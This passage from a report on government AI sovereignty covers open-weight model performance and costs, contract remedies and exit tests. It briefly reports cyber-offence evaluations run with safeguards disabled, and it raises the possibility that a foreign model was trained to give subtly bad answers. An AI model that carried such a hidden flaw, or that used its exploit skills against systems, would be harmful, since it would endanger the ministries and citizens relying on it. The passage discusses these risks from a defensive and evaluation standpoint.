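Speed was a bigger problem. On a machine with ten NVIDIA L40 graphics chips and 100 people using it at once, nearly all answers of a few sentences arrived within 30 seconds. With 500 people, some took about 90 seconds. The much smaller 8B model served 500 people within 15 seconds, but its answers were far worse.

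The scores may overstate Gervásio's performance, because the judge was Llama 3.3, the model it was built from. Similarity to a reference answer is also a rough measure of whether a citizen gets the right help. Branco and colleagues call their system affordable but don't compare its cost with that of the commercial service. Still, the result is convincing for a narrow task where the answers are already on a website. Many ministries have tasks like that, including some on classified networks.

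### How far open-weight models lag, and what they cost

The gap between open-weight and closed models is bigger on harder tasks. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe as the most capable open-weight model at the time. British and American government testers compared its hacking skills with those of the best closed models.

In one test, the models tried to exploit 41 recent flaws in the V8 engine, which runs the code on web pages. The best closed models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

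The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so a ministry using the ordinary commercial versions would see a smaller gap. Both kinds of model have improved since July. The gap matters most to agencies that defend networks, because they need to find flaws before attackers do. It matters less for sorting logs or summarising reports.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as Gervásio 70B. Even at four bits each, its weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes, but the Lisbon machine's ten chips have 480 gigabytes of memory in total. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI processors. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 processors costs $3 billion to $5 billion and draws 130 to 180 megawatts. At the same cost and power per processor, a ministry could run Kimi K3 at two sites for roughly the following amounts over five years.

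| Cost over five years | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Processors and supporting equipment | 128 × $30,000 to $50,000 | $3.8 million to $6.4 million |
| Electricity | 166 to 230 kilowatts at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour | $1.1 million to $1.5 million |
| Ten engineers | 10 × $240,000 × 5 | $12 million |
| Total | | about $17 million to $20 million |

That is about $3.4 million to $4 million a year, or roughly 30 percent of the hypothetical agency's $12 million cloud bill. Engineers account for most of this cost, so several ministries could save money by sharing them. The actual cost could be considerably higher, because 64 processors is a minimum and a busy ministry might need several times as many.

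Another difficulty is that the best open-weight models now come from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, and a Western defence ministry would have good reason to hesitate before using them. An air gap stops a model from sending secrets to China, but the model could still have been trained to give subtly bad answers. Testing reduces that risk without removing it. American open-weight models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron avoid the Chinese connection.

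Future supply is less certain. China could stop its companies from publishing new weights. In July 2026, the United States was also reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and companies including Microsoft and NVIDIA publicly defended open weights. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights rather than rely on a hosted copy.

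An agency that runs an open-weight model also has to maintain it. When a user finds a way around a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can fix the problem for everyone. The agency has to find and fix such problems itself, patch the surrounding software and test each replacement model. Meta has no duty to give the Portuguese government a successor to Llama 3.3.

### Relabelling or realism

Some researchers think companies have turned sovereignty into a product and emptied it of meaning. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare today's suppliers with the American and British oil companies that operated in the Middle East in the twentieth century. Those companies signed concessions that gave them exclusive rights over land and much of the power that normally belongs to a state. The researchers think AI suppliers may likewise offer "sovereignty"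 on terms that leave the supplier in control. They accept that the comparison is imperfect, since the oil companies came to extract a resource and AI companies claim to provide one. They recommend measuring how much technology the buyer actually gains.

Others reply that full independence is impossible. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, argue that complete self-reliance is neither feasible nor desirable, because even the United States and China depend on foreign parts and materials. Both work for the consulting firm Accenture, though they write in a personal capacity. They treat the question as a budget problem in which a government spends on data, computing, models and local values, and also chooses how open to be to foreign partners. Openness, O, runs from 0 (closed off) to 1 (fully connected). Solving their equations gives the best level:

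O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

Here α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty, g and k describe what it gains from openness, p is the harm from being exposed, and λ is how much it worries about that harm. If α and p are 0.5, g is 1, k is 4 and λ is 1, the best level of openness is 0.75. Doubling λ to 2 lowers it to 0.25, and doubling λ again lowers it to zero. The formula can therefore support isolation as easily as partnership, and nobody knows the true values. The paper's conclusion that countries need "managed interdependence" comes more from its reading of history and supply chains than from the mathematics.

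The costs are better evidence for Woodward and Rogoyski's position. They expect a single leading model to cost $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027, and a country that wanted to keep up would have to spend more every year. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, a small fraction of what one leading training cluster needs. They also cite a Center for a New American Security index in which about 70 percent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one.

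Woodward and Rogoyski instead propose a layered strategy, which keeps the parts a country can afford under its own control:

| Layer | Estimated cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| National machines that run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of access to a foreign model |
| Legal control over data and the power to audit AI systems | Modest | Foreign access to sensitive data |
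| Open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by commercial developers |
| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or run the technology |

They would add negotiated guarantees of access, machines shared between countries, and basic cybersecurity. They think these measures give a country with limited resources more protection per pound than training its own model.

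The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Yew and colleagues are right that a buyer learns very little from the word "sovereign", since it covers both secured space on a company's infrastructure and infrastructure the government owns. But an air-gapped system that an American company can't switch off is a real improvement, even if it runs American software. Jarnecki takes no side on whether the hyperscalers' products are truly sovereign. He recommends that each government decide what it means by "sovereign" and which functions need independence. For systems that can't tolerate interruption, the people he interviewed favoured using several clouds with a backup on the government's own premises.

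### Notice, stored copies and exit tests

Contracts can reduce dependence to some extent at much lower cost. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend clauses that guarantee both notice and help with moving to another supplier. The notice period needs to be as long as the move takes. The Pentagon needed more than 180 days to replace Claude, and the invented agency would need nine months to change its cloud host, so 60 or 90 days' notice would not help either much.

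A notice clause binds only the supplier, and no contract could have made Anthropic keep serving foreign customers for another six months after the US government ordered it to restrict Fable. Promises to challenge foreign data orders are also limited, because some orders forbid the supplier to tell its customer. A contract can still provide refunds and help with moving data, and it can protect the customer if the supplier leaves for commercial reasons.

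Another remedy is a right to keep using what the supplier has already delivered. For an AI model, the agency would hold the weights on its own machines, with a licence that continues after the supplier withdraws. The copies of Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks kept working throughout the dispute in much this way. A developer that won't hand over its weights might agree to software escrow, in which a third party stores a copy and releases it if the supplier fails to meet its obligations. Microsoft made a related promise in 2025 to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if necessary.

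Escrow creates a new target for thieves, and Jarnecki warns that a leak would replace a legal risk with a security risk. Releasing American weights to a foreign ministry could also violate the export order that caused the problem. An ally would be safer with a copy already on its own machines, and safer still with open weights. In either case, it would need enough processors to run the model.

An exit test shows whether any of this would work. JEDI's bidders had to price a portability test, but the contract ended before anyone could run one. Ukraine's battlefield system, Delta, uses almost no services that belong to a single cloud company, and its engineers are confident that they could move it to another host quickly. One reason for this design was that the law allowing government data abroad will lapse six months after martial law ends. The design also makes it harder for Delta to use the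 most advanced cloud services.

A useful test for AI would block all access to the main supplier, including its login system, and have staff do their normal work on the backup for several days. The agency would record how long the switch took, which tasks failed and how many people the backup could serve, and would have to repeat the test whenever either model changed. If the hypothetical agency tested its five most important applications twice a year, and each application took one person-month per test, it would spend $200,000 a year, less than 2 percent of its cloud bill.
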